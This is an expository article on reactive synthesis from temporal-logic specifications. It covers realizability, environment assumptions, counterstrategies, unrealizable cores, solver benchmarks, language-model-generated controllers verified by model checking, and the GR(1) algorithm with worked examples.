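# Environment assumptions and unrealizable specifications in reactive synthesis

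## What it means to meet a specification against every environment

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification of what it must do. The controller is a reactive system, which means it runs indefinitely and keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings. Examples include hardware circuits, communication protocols, and robot control software. A synthesis algorithm either builds a controller that meets the specification or reports that none exists.

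The system is the controller being built, and it chooses the outputs. The environment is everything outside the system's control that chooses the inputs, which may include users, other programs, sensors and the weather. In the standard form of the problem, the environment is an unrestricted adversary that may choose any input at any step, with full knowledge of the system's strategy. A specification is realizable if some system strategy satisfies it against every environment behaviour. Many sensible specifications are unrealizable, and designers usually repair them by adding an assumption, a property they expect the environment to have. How far the finished controller can be trusted then depends on that assumption.

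### Church's problem and temporal logic

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, states it with two sets of true-or-false variables, the inputs and the outputs. At each of infinitely many steps, the environment sets the inputs and the system sets the outputs. The resulting infinite sequence is a run, and a specification is a set of acceptable runs. A strategy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next outputs. The strategy is correct if every infinite sequence of inputs, combined with the outputs the strategy produces, gives an acceptable run.

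Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a bus between two clients. Client 1 requests the bus through the input r1 and receives it through the output g1; client 2 uses r2 and g2. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once, and it must answer every request with a grant, at the same step or later. One correct arbiter ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn, forever. The specification allows grants without requests, so anyone who wants to rule them out must add that requirement.

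Church's problem originally came with a logic that refers to points in time explicitly. Since the 1980s most work has used linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs. LTL takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then, ↔ for exactly when) and adds operators that refer to later steps of a run:

- G p, "globally": p holds now and at every later step. G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) means that the two clients never hold the bus together.
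- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step. F g1 means that client 1 gets the bus sooner or later.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step. X g1 means that client 1 gets the bus one step from now.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that. ¬g2 U g1 means that client 1 does get the bus, and client 2 does not get it first.
- p W q, "weak until": the same without the promise that q ever comes, so p may simply hold forever. ¬g1 W r1 means that client 1 gets no grant before it first asks, and none at all if it never asks.

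Operators can be nested, as in GF p, which means that p holds infinitely often. The arbiter's whole specification is G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2).

The first part of that formula is a safety property, and the other two are liveness properties. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines a safety property as one where every violating run has a finite prefix that no continuation can fix, and a liveness property as one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. Once both grants are on, for example, the run has violated the safety property whatever happens next. But a client that has waited a million steps may still get its grant, so a monitor watching the bus can never report that G(r1 → F g1) has failed. Some properties combine the two kinds. For example, p U q is the conjunction of the safety property p W q and the liveness property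 F q.

### Who moves first in a step

A Moore machine is a finite-state controller whose output depends only on its current state, so it produces each step's output before receiving that step's input. A Mealy machine receives the input first and computes its output from both the current state and that input.

The difference between Mealy and Moore machines can decide whether a specification is realizable. The documentation of ltlsynt, a synthesis tool in the Spot software library, uses an AND gate as its first example, specified as G((a ∧ b) ↔ c) with inputs a and b and output c. A Mealy machine with one state satisfies this formula, but no Moore machine can, because the environment sees c before choosing a and b and can always pick values that violate the formula. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, state that a formula has a Mealy implementation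 if and only if the formula with every output o replaced by X o has a Moore implementation. For the gate, the Moore machine outputs the conjunction of the previous step's inputs.

Bloem and colleagues let the environment move first in each step, while Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, let the system move first by default. Interpreting a verdict of "unrealizable" therefore requires knowing which convention the tool applied. Putting the next operator X in front of an output may be enough to make the specification realizable.

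### Satisfiable is weaker than realizable

A formula is satisfiable if at least one run makes it true. Around 1981, Pierre Wolper and E. Allen Emerson, each in his own temporal logic, tested whether a program exists by checking satisfiability, and extracted the program from a satisfying model. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, objects that such a program is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. The test is right for a closed system, which has no environment, but in an open system the environment chooses some of the values in the run.

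Kupferman and colleagues give the example G(q ↔ X p), where p is an input and q is an output. The formula requires the output at each step to equal the input at the next step. It is satisfiable, since it holds in the run where p and q are always true. But the system cannot guarantee it, because it must set q before the environment chooses the next p, and the environment can then choose the opposite value. Letting the system see the current input does not help, since the formula concerns the next one. The system can satisfy the reversed formula, G(p ↔ X q), by repeating the previous input.

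Pnueli described such unrealizable specifications as requiring clairvoyance. *Synthesis with Clairvoyance* considers systems that base their outputs on future inputs. With unlimited look-ahead, realizability becomes "universal satisfiability", which means that for every input sequence, some output sequence makes the formula true. G(q ↔ X p) is universally satisfiable because a system that knows the whole input sequence can set q at each step to the next value of p. Satisfiability is the weakest of the three requirements, since it needs only one run that satisfies the formula. Universal satisfiability is stronger and needs a satisfying output sequence for each complete input sequence. Realizability is the strongest and needs a single strategy that chooses outputs step by step, without seeing future inputs, and satisfies the formula for every input sequence.

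Pnueli and Rosner (1988), in *A framework for the synthesis of reactive modules*, expressed the strongest demand as a formula. For a specification φ(x, y) with input x and output y, a program exists if and only if (∀x)(∃y) A φ(x, y) is valid over all tree models, where A means "along every branch". The trees rule out clairvoyance. Each tree splits at every step according to the possible inputs, and each node is labelled with the system's chosen output. All futures that pass through a node share its output, so the output cannot depend on which of those futures occurs. Pnueli and Rosner (1989) continued this work in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, and Kupferman and colleagues credit Pnueli and Rosner with starting the modern approach.

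In the same year, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper reached the idea from the perspective of someone writing specifications by hand, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*. They borrowed the word "realizability" from intuitionistic logic. They attribute the subtler failures to the specifier "specifying the behavior of part of the universe outside the implementor's control". They make this exact for safety properties, where a specification is unrealizable if and only if it constrains the environment, meaning that the environment makes the bad thing happen in some sequence of states. With liveness properties, it is much harder to tell by inspection whether a formula constrains the environment, so one needs an algorithm.

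### The game on a graph

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found such an algorithm in 1969 by treating the problem as a game between the system and the environment. A modern version for LTL starts by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite graph whose current state records everything about the past that still matters. The automaton must be deterministic so that each sequence of choices by the two players leads to exactly one play. The algorithm then splits every step of the automaton into a move by the system and a move by the environment, and looks for a strategy that wins from the initial state.

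The automaton for the requirement G(r → F g) on one client of the arbiter has two states, "nothing pending" and "request pending". It moves to "request pending" when a request arrives without a simultaneous grant, and returns to "nothing pending" at the next grant. The system wins a play if the automaton visits "nothing pending" infinitely often. Granting at every step achieves this, as do many strategies that grant less often.

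What counts as winning depends on the formula. In a reachability game the system must visit some target state at least once, and in a safety game it must never leave a set of good states. A Büchi game, like the one for the single client, requires infinitely many visits to a target set. Parity games cover the rest of LTL. Each state carries a number, and the system wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. (A Büchi game is the case where target states carry 0 and all others carry 1.)

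To solve a safety game, an algorithm starts with the set of all good states and deletes every state from which some environment move leaves the system no reply that stays in the set. Deleting these states may make others fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the system can stay in the set forever by choosing replies that lead to other remaining states. For a reachability game, the algorithm starts with the target states and keeps adding states from which the system can force its way into the set. Solving a Büchi game nests one of these computations inside the other. Safety games take time linear in the size of the graph, and Büchi games take time quadratic in the number of positions. In all of these games, including parity games, the winner needs no memory beyond the current position, so the winning strategy translates directly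 into a finite-state machine.

In an infinite game, the environment doesn't necessarily have a winning strategy when the system lacks one. David Gale and F. M. Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct games in which neither player has a winning strategy, although Abadi and colleagues call the specifications of this sort that they know of artificial. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the winning condition is a Borel set, a class that includes everything expressible in LTL. This property, called determinacy, means that every unrealizable LTL specification has a counterstrategy, a single environment strategy that defeats every system, even one whose designer knew the counterstrategy in advance. The counterstrategy can be represented as a finite-state machine, so an engineer can inspect it.

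Determinacy depends on leaving the environment unrestricted. If the earlier formula G(q ↔ X p) only has to be satisfied against environments with a single state, whose input never changes, there are two possible environments, one where p is always true and one where p is always false. For each one, some system satisfies the formula, but no system satisfies it against both, so neither player has a winning strategy. Kupferman and colleagues prove that for every bound k on the number of environment states, some formula can be satisfied against each environment within the bound separately, but no single system satisfies it against all of them.

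The algorithm's weakness is the size of the automata it builds. A formula of length n translates into a nondeterministic automaton with up to 2^O(n) states, and making that automaton deterministic adds a second exponential. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 gives about a thousand states after the first step and a number with 309 digits after the second. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so doubly exponential time is sufficient, and no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. The controller itself may also need doubly exponentially many states. By comparison, checking a finished system against an LTL formula takes only polynomial memory. Bloem and colleagues recall that the result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners. Much of the later progress came from restricted languages such as GR(1), a form of assumptions and guarantees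 with an efficient algorithm.

### What the adversarial reading buys, and what it costs

The benefit is a guarantee that needs no model of the environment's behaviour. The designer doesn't have to guess what users want or estimate probabilities, as stochastic games that combine chance with an adversary would require. If the arbiter is correct against every input sequence, it is correct even with broken or malicious clients, including clients that haven't been built yet.

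Meeting a specification against every environment still depends on modelling assumptions. The guarantee covers only the inputs that the designer declared, and it holds only if the timing of moves in the real device matches the game. Abadi and colleagues use a general model in which the system and environment do not take turns. In that model, even "the register eventually equals 1" is unrealizable, because the environment can keep acting and never let the system move. The specification may become realizable if only fair runs count, meaning those in which the system gets a chance to move. This difficulty does not arise in a game with strict turns, because the rules assume that the system always gets to move.

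The drawback is that the adversary also does things no real environment would do. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) starts from the premise that a hostile enough environment can defeat any system. Pnueli's version of the arbiter shows that little hostility is needed. Under its protocol, a client raises its request and holds it until the grant arrives, keeps the bus with no time limit, and then lowers the request, after which the arbiter withdraws the grant. The arbiter may not withdraw the grant earlier. Each client's grant must match its request infinitely often, and the two grants must never be on at the same time.

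The environment wins this game. Client 1 requests the bus, the arbiter must eventually grant it, and client 1 never releases it. When client 2 then requests the bus, granting the request would violate mutual exclusion, but refusing forever would mean the request is never granted. The arbiter that alternated between its clients regardless of their requests avoided this problem only because it could take the bus back.

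As Pnueli points out, the specification lacks an obligation on the clients to release the bus. In LTL, one can write this obligation as G(g1 → F ¬r1) for client 1, and likewise for client 2, and require the arbiter's guarantees only if these assumptions hold. The new specification, assumptions → guarantees, is realizable because the arbiter can serve one waiting client, wait for the release, and then serve the other. It is also weaker than the original. If one client keeps the bus forever, the run satisfies the implication whatever the arbiter does, even if both grants are on at once.

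## Checking whether a specification can be met, and why it cannot

The obligation missing from Pnueli's arbiter is obvious once pointed out, but such gaps are hard to see in a specification with dozens of formulas, so designers use a solver to check whether the specification can be met. A verdict of "unrealizable" doesn't show which formula to change, and much of the work described here is about explaining why a specification is unrealizable.

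### From the formula to a counterstrategy

The solver turns the specification into a parity game, as in the previous section, and computes which player wins. The Spot tool ltlsynt can stop after reporting REALIZABLE or UNREALIZABLE. Newer solvers try not to build the whole automaton. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a tool that builds part of the automaton, checks whether that part already decides the game, and extends it if not. A machine-learned heuristic chooses which part to build next. A bad choice slows the tool down but cannot produce a wrong verdict, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

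If the environment wins, the solver can extract a counterstrategy from the solved game by recording one winning input for each reachable position. The counterstrategy is a machine that reads the system's outputs and produces its inputs. It is a Mealy machine if the system is a Moore machine, which moves first, and a Moore machine if the system is a Mealy machine.

While formalizing hardware designs, Chatterjee and colleagues found a specification that was particularly hard to analyse. They simplified it to two input signals, req and cancel, and one output signal, grant.

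- G(req → X F grant): every request gets a grant, at the next step or later.
- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a cancel or a grant, the next step has no grant.

The game's state must record whether a request is waiting and whether the previous step forbids a grant now. Suppose the environment raises both req and cancel in the first step. Whatever the system did in that step, a request is now waiting, since a grant in the same step doesn't count, and the cancel forbids a grant in the next step. In that next step the system has to keep grant off, and the environment raises cancel again, which returns the game to the same state. The environment can repeat this forever, so the request is never granted.

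The same two inputs lead to that position from everywhere else in the game, so the environment wins from every position. Its counterstrategy needs only one state, in which it raises req and cancel at every step regardless of the output. The counterstrategy must include req, because if the environment only sent cancel, the system could satisfy both formulas by never granting. Assuming G ¬cancel would make the specification realizable, but the resulting controller could ignore the cancel signal, and weaker assumptions also suffice.

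### Three causes, with different repairs

Some specifications contain guarantees that contradict each other. Pnueli gives the smallest case, g ∧ ¬g, which no run satisfies. A satisfiability check finds such a contradiction without solving a game. The designer has to change a guarantee, because the only assumption that would make the specification realizable is one that no environment can keep. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study on a small robot, many early failures were of this sort. The specifiers had forgotten to list an alternative in a safety constraint, and the system could not satisfy the constraint without it.

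Other specifications require the system to foresee inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss `(out U in1) ∨ (¬out U in2)`, where the system must keep `out` true until `in1` arrives, or false until `in2` arrives. If the designer assumes that at least one of the inputs eventually arrives, a system that knew which one was coming could meet the specification. But a real system must choose a value for `out` at the first step, and the environment can then send only the input that doesn't fit that choice. The designer can fix this by letting the system decide later, or by assuming that a particular input will arrive. For example, assuming `F in1` is enough, because the system can then keep `out` true until `in1` arrives.

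In the cancel example, the system could know the entire input sequence in advance and still have no acceptable output, so the problem is that the environment has too much power. The designer can restrict the environment with an assumption, or weaken the guarantee so that a request lapses while cancel stays on.

The last two cases differ in whether a countertrace exists. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe a countertrace as a fixed input sequence for which no output sequence satisfies the specification. The constant sequence of req and cancel is an example. An unrealizable specification without a countertrace is universally satisfiable, like G(q ↔ X p) in the previous section, and the system fails only because its outputs cannot depend on future inputs. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that countertraces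 are hard to compute.

Conflicting guarantees are harder to distinguish from a too-powerful environment. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example G(in → X out) ∧ G(out → X ¬out). If in is on for two consecutive steps, the first formula requires out at both of the following steps, but the second forbids out at two consecutive steps. The guarantees therefore conflict on those inputs and on no others. Whether to change a guarantee or add an assumption depends on whether the real device can send in at two consecutive steps. The specification doesn't contain that information, so no solver can determine which change to make.

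### Unrealizable cores

An unrealizable core is a subset of the guarantees that is already unrealizable by itself. It is minimal if dropping any one of its members makes the rest realizable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate this with an arbiter that has an extra input a, which is on when the shared resource is accessible:

- φ1 = G(r1 → F g1)
- φ2 = G(r2 → F g2)
- φ3 = G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))

The environment wins by sending a request and keeping input a off forever. There are two minimal cores, {φ1, φ3} and {φ2, φ3}. A designer who changes only φ1 still has an unrealizable specification, because φ2 and φ3 remain unrealizable together.

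The tools described in *Spectra* (2019), a specification language for reactive systems, compute a core with the DDmin algorithm. DDmin removes groups of guarantees, rechecks realizability, and keeps a removal if the remainder is still unrealizable. The guarantees left at the end form the core, and the editor highlights them. The core is only locally minimal, so a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the specification, and a designer should expect to repeat the check after each repair.

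A core narrows the search for the cause but does not identify it. In the cancel example, the core consists of both formulas. The system could satisfy the rule about requests alone by granting at every step, and the rule about cancel alone by never granting. The two formulas are compatible on any run where cancel eventually stays off, even though they appear to contradict each other.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah offer two repairs for their arbiter. One is to assume GF a, that the resource becomes accessible infinitely often. The other weakens φ1 to G(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)), and φ2 likewise, so that the arbiter need not grant client 1's request while the resource is inaccessible or client 2 has it. Both repairs work if the system sees a before it grants, since it can then grant exactly when a is on. But Kress-Gazit and Torfah let the system move first, so neither repair is enough. The environment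 can turn a off whenever the system grants, and a single grant then violates φ3. If the system never grants, a stays on forever, so the assumption holds but the clients' requests are never granted. The effect of move order is easy to miss, which is a reason to rerun the solver on any repaired specification, using the order of moves that the device will really have.

### Reading a counterstrategy, or playing against it

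For the arbiter with input a, the counterstrategy is easy to follow. It raises r1 once and then keeps every input off. Counterstrategies for larger specifications can be too big to inspect, so researchers have tried several ways of shrinking them. Some researchers prune the parts that don't contribute to defeating the system. For safety properties, a tool can look for a finite set of finite input sequences that together defeat every system, trying longer and longer sequences until it finds such a set. The Spectra tools summarize the counterstrategy and annotate the summary with invariants that show how the environment forces the violation.

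*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) deals with games that one player wins in finitely many steps because of the safety formulas alone. It proposes an abstract counterstrategy, a table that gives, for each round and each input, either a fixed value or a note that the value depends on the system's behaviour. The tool fills in the table by solving the game repeatedly, each time constraining the environment's behaviour in one round and checking whether the outcome changes. For G(in → X out) ∧ G(out → X ¬out), the table could be as short as "in is on in rounds one and two".

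In another approach, the designer plays against the tool, which follows the counterstrategy, by choosing the outputs that a correct controller should produce. At some point something unexpected happens, such as an action failing to change the state as it should or an environment move violating an assertion, and this points to the faulty formula. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016) describes such a debugger, Termite, and its drawbacks. The user needs a good understanding of both the specification and the expected controller, and in the worst case writes the whole controller by hand before finding the bug. The paper recommends building specifications incrementally, so that a failure has few possible sources.

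In the forklift study, the team used interactive play with some success on moderately complicated failures. But when a new environment variable made one variant of the specification unrealizable, the Java code generated for exploring the counterstrategy was too large to compile. The team also could not easily cut the specification down to its relevant parts. Counterstrategies can also supply new assumptions, which *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) extracts from them automatically.

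### What current solvers can handle

The doubly exponential worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular specification is to check. Better evidence comes from SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition. Křetínský and colleagues counted 1,585 LTL specifications in its 2025 benchmark set and ran four solvers on all of them, allowing 30 minutes for each specification.

| Solver | Realizability decided | Mealy machine built | Circuit built |
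|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

All four solvers solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. Only the other 533 can show a difference between the solvers, so a lead of a few dozen is significant. The SemML developers made these measurements themselves. In the 2025 competition, ltlsynt won the LTL tracks, though Křetínský and colleagues say that new benchmarks had triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix.

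The table gives designers more reason for optimism about moderate specifications than about large ones. Many benchmarks are families that grow with a parameter, such as the number of clients. When Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues tested solvers on 57 such families at the largest size in the competition, the best symbolic solvers solved 19.

### Language models that propose controllers

That figure comes from *Natural Synthesis* (2026), in which Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues replaced the game solver with a large reasoning model, a language model that generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The model receives the specification, stripped of names and comments, and writes a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. If the model classifies the specification as realizable, the circuit is the controller. Otherwise, the circuit is an environment strategy, with inputs and outputs swapped.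 A model checker then tries to prove that the circuit does what it should. If the checker finds a run that violates the requirement, the model receives that run with an instruction to repair the circuit.

This division of labour is useful because checking a controller is easier than finding one. The model's guesses need not be reliable, since only a circuit that passes the model checker counts as a solution.

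Schmitt and colleagues count 1,586 benchmarks in the competition's 2025 set. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of them at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 and then 1,355. The competition's winner, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297. GPT-5.5's first-attempt solutions included 752 environment strategies and 640 controllers, so the method also works as a test for unrealizability. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 benchmarks. In an earlier test by Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, GPT-5 solved 229, but that test included no unrealizable specifications, provided no counterexamples and used circuits described gate by gate.

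The lead over symbolic solvers is smaller than the comparison with ltlsynt suggests. SemML 2.0 built circuits for 1,375 specifications, or 1,392 in a faster mode that produces larger circuits, which reduces the gap from 170 to 92 or 75. This comparison is rough because the machines and time limits differed. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have been trained on them, and removing names and comments doesn't rule this out. If they were, the verified circuits would still be correct, but the success rate might be a poor guide to performance on new specifications.

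A more basic limit is that when the reasoning model produces no circuit that passes, the designer doesn't learn whether the specification is realizable. A symbolic solver with enough time and memory always determines this. Some of the unsolved cases may even have had correct circuits, since *Natural Synthesis* reports that a significant fraction ended in model-checking timeouts. The results also depend on proprietary models that can change or disappear, and repeated runs can give different answers.

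Schmitt and colleagues also wrote English descriptions of the 57 large specifications by hand and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them into formal ones. On average over three runs, the checker proved about 9 of the translations equivalent to the original and about 9 different from it. Around 13 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check timed out on the remaining 26. The model still produced circuits that satisfied the original formal specification in 30 of the 57 cases when it translated the description first, and in about 32 when it worked directly from the English. A designer with no original specification can only verify the circuit against the translation, and so still has to read the formulas.

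## Writing assumptions in a form that can be solved efficiently

A designer who repairs a specification by adding assumptions has two lists of formulas, one about the environment and one about the system. Generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL for specifications of this kind. It restricts the form of each formula so that the solver can skip the automaton construction that makes LTL synthesis doubly exponential. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published the GR(1) synthesis algorithm in 2006, and Bloem and colleagues later wrote the full account.

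### The six parts of a GR(1) specification

Each side has three kinds of formula. An initial formula restricts the first step, a safety formula restricts every move from one step to the next, and a liveness formula gives a condition that must hold infinitely often. The two sides differ in which signals their formulas may use.

| Part | Form | Environment's formulas may mention | System's formulas may mention |
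|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | ψ | inputs | inputs and outputs |
| Safety | G ψ | current inputs and outputs, next inputs | current and next inputs and outputs |
| Liveness | GF ψ | current inputs and outputs | current inputs and outputs |

The differences follow from the order of moves. In each step, the environment chooses its inputs before the system chooses its outputs, so a rule about the next inputs can depend on the current outputs but not on the next ones. For example, *Anzu* (2007), which describes an early GR(1) tool, shows part of an input file for a buffer that includes the assumption G(¬BtR0 → X ¬RtB0). BtR0 is a signal from the buffer to a receiver, and RtB0 is the receiver's reply. If the buffer's signal is off, the reply must be off one step later.

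The initial and safety formulas define the legal moves of a game, and a side with no legal move loses. For infinite plays, let p₁, …, pₘ be the conditions in the environment's liveness formulas and q₁, …, qₙ those in the system's. The system wins the play if

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

Pnueli put his bus arbiter into this form. He wrote the rules for raising and lowering requests and grants as safety formulas. Client 1's obligation to release the bus became the assumption GF ¬(r1 ∧ g1), and the arbiter's obligation to serve client 1 became the guarantee GF (g1 ↔ r1). Client 2 has a corresponding assumption and guarantee.

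### Three nested computations

The algorithm works on sets of states, where a state assigns a value to every input and output. Its basic operation is the controllable predecessor. For a set T of states, CPre(T) contains every state from which the system can force the next state into T, meaning that for each legal input the system has a legal output that leads to T.

With one guarantee GF q and no assumption, the problem is a Büchi game, and its winning states are

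νW. μR. (q ∧ CPre(W)) ∨ CPre(R).

The symbol μ marks a set that grows from the empty set, as in a reachability game, and ν marks one that shrinks from the set of all states, as in a safety game. R contains the states from which the system can reach q, and each round adds states one step further back. A state where q holds counts as reaching q only if the system can move from it into W, so the states left in W at the end are those from which the system can reach q infinitely often.

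An assumption GF p gives the system a second way to win, since the system owes nothing further if p stays false forever. But the system often can't keep p false by itself, because the environment may make p true whenever it likes. The algorithm therefore needs a third set, S, of states in which the system can safely wait:

νW. μR. νS. (q ∧ CPre(W)) ∨ CPre(R) ∨ (¬p ∧ CPre(S)).

In each state of S, either q holds and the system can continue from there, or the system can move closer to q by entering R, or p is false and the system can keep the play inside S. If the environment keeps p false forever, the play may stay in S forever, but then the assumption fails. If the environment makes p true, the third option no longer applies, so the system must be able to use one of the first two. It can move closer to q only finitely many times before reaching it, because R was complete after finitely many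 rounds.

With several guarantees, the algorithm computes one set Wⱼ for each and links them in a cycle. After reaching qⱼ the system must be able to go on towards qⱼ₊₁, and after qₙ towards q₁ again. With several assumptions, the algorithm computes S separately for each pᵢ and takes the union, since one failed assumption is enough. The result is the largest collection of sets W₁, …, Wₙ that satisfies

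Wⱼ = μR. ⋁ᵢ νS. (qⱼ ∧ CPre(Wⱼ₊₁)) ∨ CPre(R) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ CPre(S))  for every j, where Wₙ₊₁ means W₁.

The specification is realizable if every legal initial input has a legal initial output that puts the game in a winning state.

Let N be the number of states, which is 2 to the power of the number of Boolean variables. Pnueli's 2006 bound is N³, from the three nested loops. Bloem and colleagues reduce it to O(mnN²) applications of CPre for m assumptions and n guarantees by starting the inner computations from earlier results. With ten Boolean variables, one assumption and one guarantee, N is 1,024 and the bound is about a million applications, ignoring constants. Because N is exponential in the number of variables, GR(1) synthesis takes singly exponential time in the size of the specification, while full LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. In practice, solvers store each set of states as a binary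 decision diagram (BDD), a compressed graph of a Boolean function, instead of listing the states one by one.

### The cancel example, solved by hand

The specification with req, cancel and grant in the previous section was unrealizable because the environment could cancel forever. One possible repair is to assume GF ¬cancel. To keep the game small, we leave out req and require GF grant, which is stronger than granting every request. The safety guarantee is still G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant), and the environment may choose cancel freely.

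The game has four states, which record the last values of cancel and grant. In the notation below, the first digit is cancel and the second is grant, so 10 means that cancel was on and grant was off. The system may turn grant on only from 00. From the other three states grant must go off, so the next state is 00 or 10, depending on the environment. This gives a simple rule for computing CPre(T):

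- 00 belongs to CPre(T) if T contains at least one of 00 and 01, and at least one of 10 and 11.
- 01, 10 and 11 belong to CPre(T) if T contains both 00 and 10.

Here p is ¬cancel and q is grant. W starts with all four states, so q ∧ CPre(W) is {01, 11}. R starts empty, and S starts with all four states in each round of R.

| Round of R | (q ∧ CPre(W)) ∨ CPre(R) | Successive values of S | R after the round |
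|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01, 11 | all four; then 01, 10, 11; then 01, 11; then no change | 01, 11 |
| 2 | 00, 01, 11 | all four; then no change | all four |
| 3 | all four | all four; then no change | all four |

In round 1, state 00 drops out of S first, because cancel is off there and the system has not yet granted. State 10 drops out next, because the environment can turn cancel off and move the play to 00. In round 2, state 00 comes back because the system can turn grant on and reach 01 or 11, which are already in R. State 10 can now stay in S as well, because the play remains in 10 if cancel stays on and moves to 00 if cancel goes off. Round 3 changes nothing. The new value of W is all four states, the same as its starting value, so the algorithm stops, and the system wins from every state.

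The strategy follows from the round in which each state entered R:

- From 01 or 11, the system has just granted, and the safety guarantee makes it turn grant off.
- From 00, which entered in round 2, it moves to a state from round 1 by turning grant on.
- From 10, it keeps grant off and waits for cancel to go off.

The controller therefore turns grant on exactly when cancel and grant were both off in the previous step. If the environment never stops cancelling, the controller waits in state 10 forever, and the assumption fails.

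Without the assumption, the environment instead wins from all four states, as it did in the previous section. Evaluating the two-level formula for Büchi games shrinks W first to {00, 01, 11}, because the system cannot force a grant from 10, and then to the empty set, because the environment can move the play to 10 after every grant.

### Remembering requests, and properties that don't fit

A guarantee such as G(r → F g), "every request is eventually granted", doesn't have the form GF ψ. The designer can fix this with a memory bit, pending, which is on while a request is waiting. The liveness guarantee becomes GF ¬pending, and a safety formula updates the bit:

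G(X pending ↔ (X ¬g ∧ (X r ∨ pending))).

At the first step, pending is on exactly when r is on and g is off. This bit encodes the two-state automaton from the first section. It is a system variable even if the designer uses it in an assumption, because its next value depends on the next output, which cannot appear in the environment's safety formulas. Each such bit doubles N and so quadruples the N² in the bound.

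Memory bits also let a specification refer to the past or to more than one step ahead. For G(a ∧ X b → XX c), for example, one bit stores the previous value of a. In general, a designer can include any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes by adding the automaton's state to the game. The designer then does some of the work that the solver would otherwise do. Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, note that this translation can be automated, but the resulting synthesis problems may take more computation to solve than those from properties written by hand.

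Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express persistence, FG p, which means that p holds forever from some point on. GR(1) also cannot directly express an individual assumption or guarantee of the form GF a → GF b. This rules out the natural assumption for a lossy channel, GF send → GF arrive, which says that messages arrive infinitely often if the system sends infinitely often. Pnueli's slides give the complexity of solving a game with k such implications as N^(2k+1), which grows quickly with k.

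A designer may replace a guarantee with a stronger one that fits the form, or an assumption with a weaker one that fits, as long as the specification stays realizable. For example, a designer who expects cancel to eventually become false and stay false, FG ¬cancel, can write the weaker GF ¬cancel, which was enough in the example above. For the channel, G(send → F arrive) fits the form but is too strong an assumption. A controller that relied on it could send a message once and wait for it to arrive, even though the real channel may have lost it.

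### Strict semantics

In the game, a system that breaks its own safety formulas loses at once, even if the environment would have broken a liveness assumption later. GR(1) synthesis therefore reads "assumptions → guarantees" more strictly than ordinary logic does. Write θe and ρe for the environment's initial and safety conditions, and θs and ρs for the system's. The game is winning for the system exactly when the conjunction of these three formulas is realizable:

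- θe → θs
- θe → G((H ρe) → ρs)
- (θe ∧ G ρe) → ((GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ))

The operator H, "historically", means that a condition has held at every step up to now. The second formula requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. A failed liveness assumption excuses the system only from its liveness guarantees. For example, Pnueli's arbiter must not turn on both grants at once, even if a client keeps the bus forever.

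Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with one input x and one output y. The environment must keep x on and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often. Under the plain implication, the system can win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its safety guarantee but makes the environment's liveness assumption fail, so the implication is true. Under strict semantics the specification is unrealizable, because a system that keeps y equal to x never turns y off while x stays on.

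Under strict semantics, realizability also depends on which side fails first. Suppose both sides must increase a counter at every step, but the environment's counter cannot exceed 10 and the system's cannot exceed 5. The plain implication is realizable because the environment must eventually break its assumption, even though the system breaks its guarantee earlier. The strict version is unrealizable, but becomes realizable if the limits are swapped.

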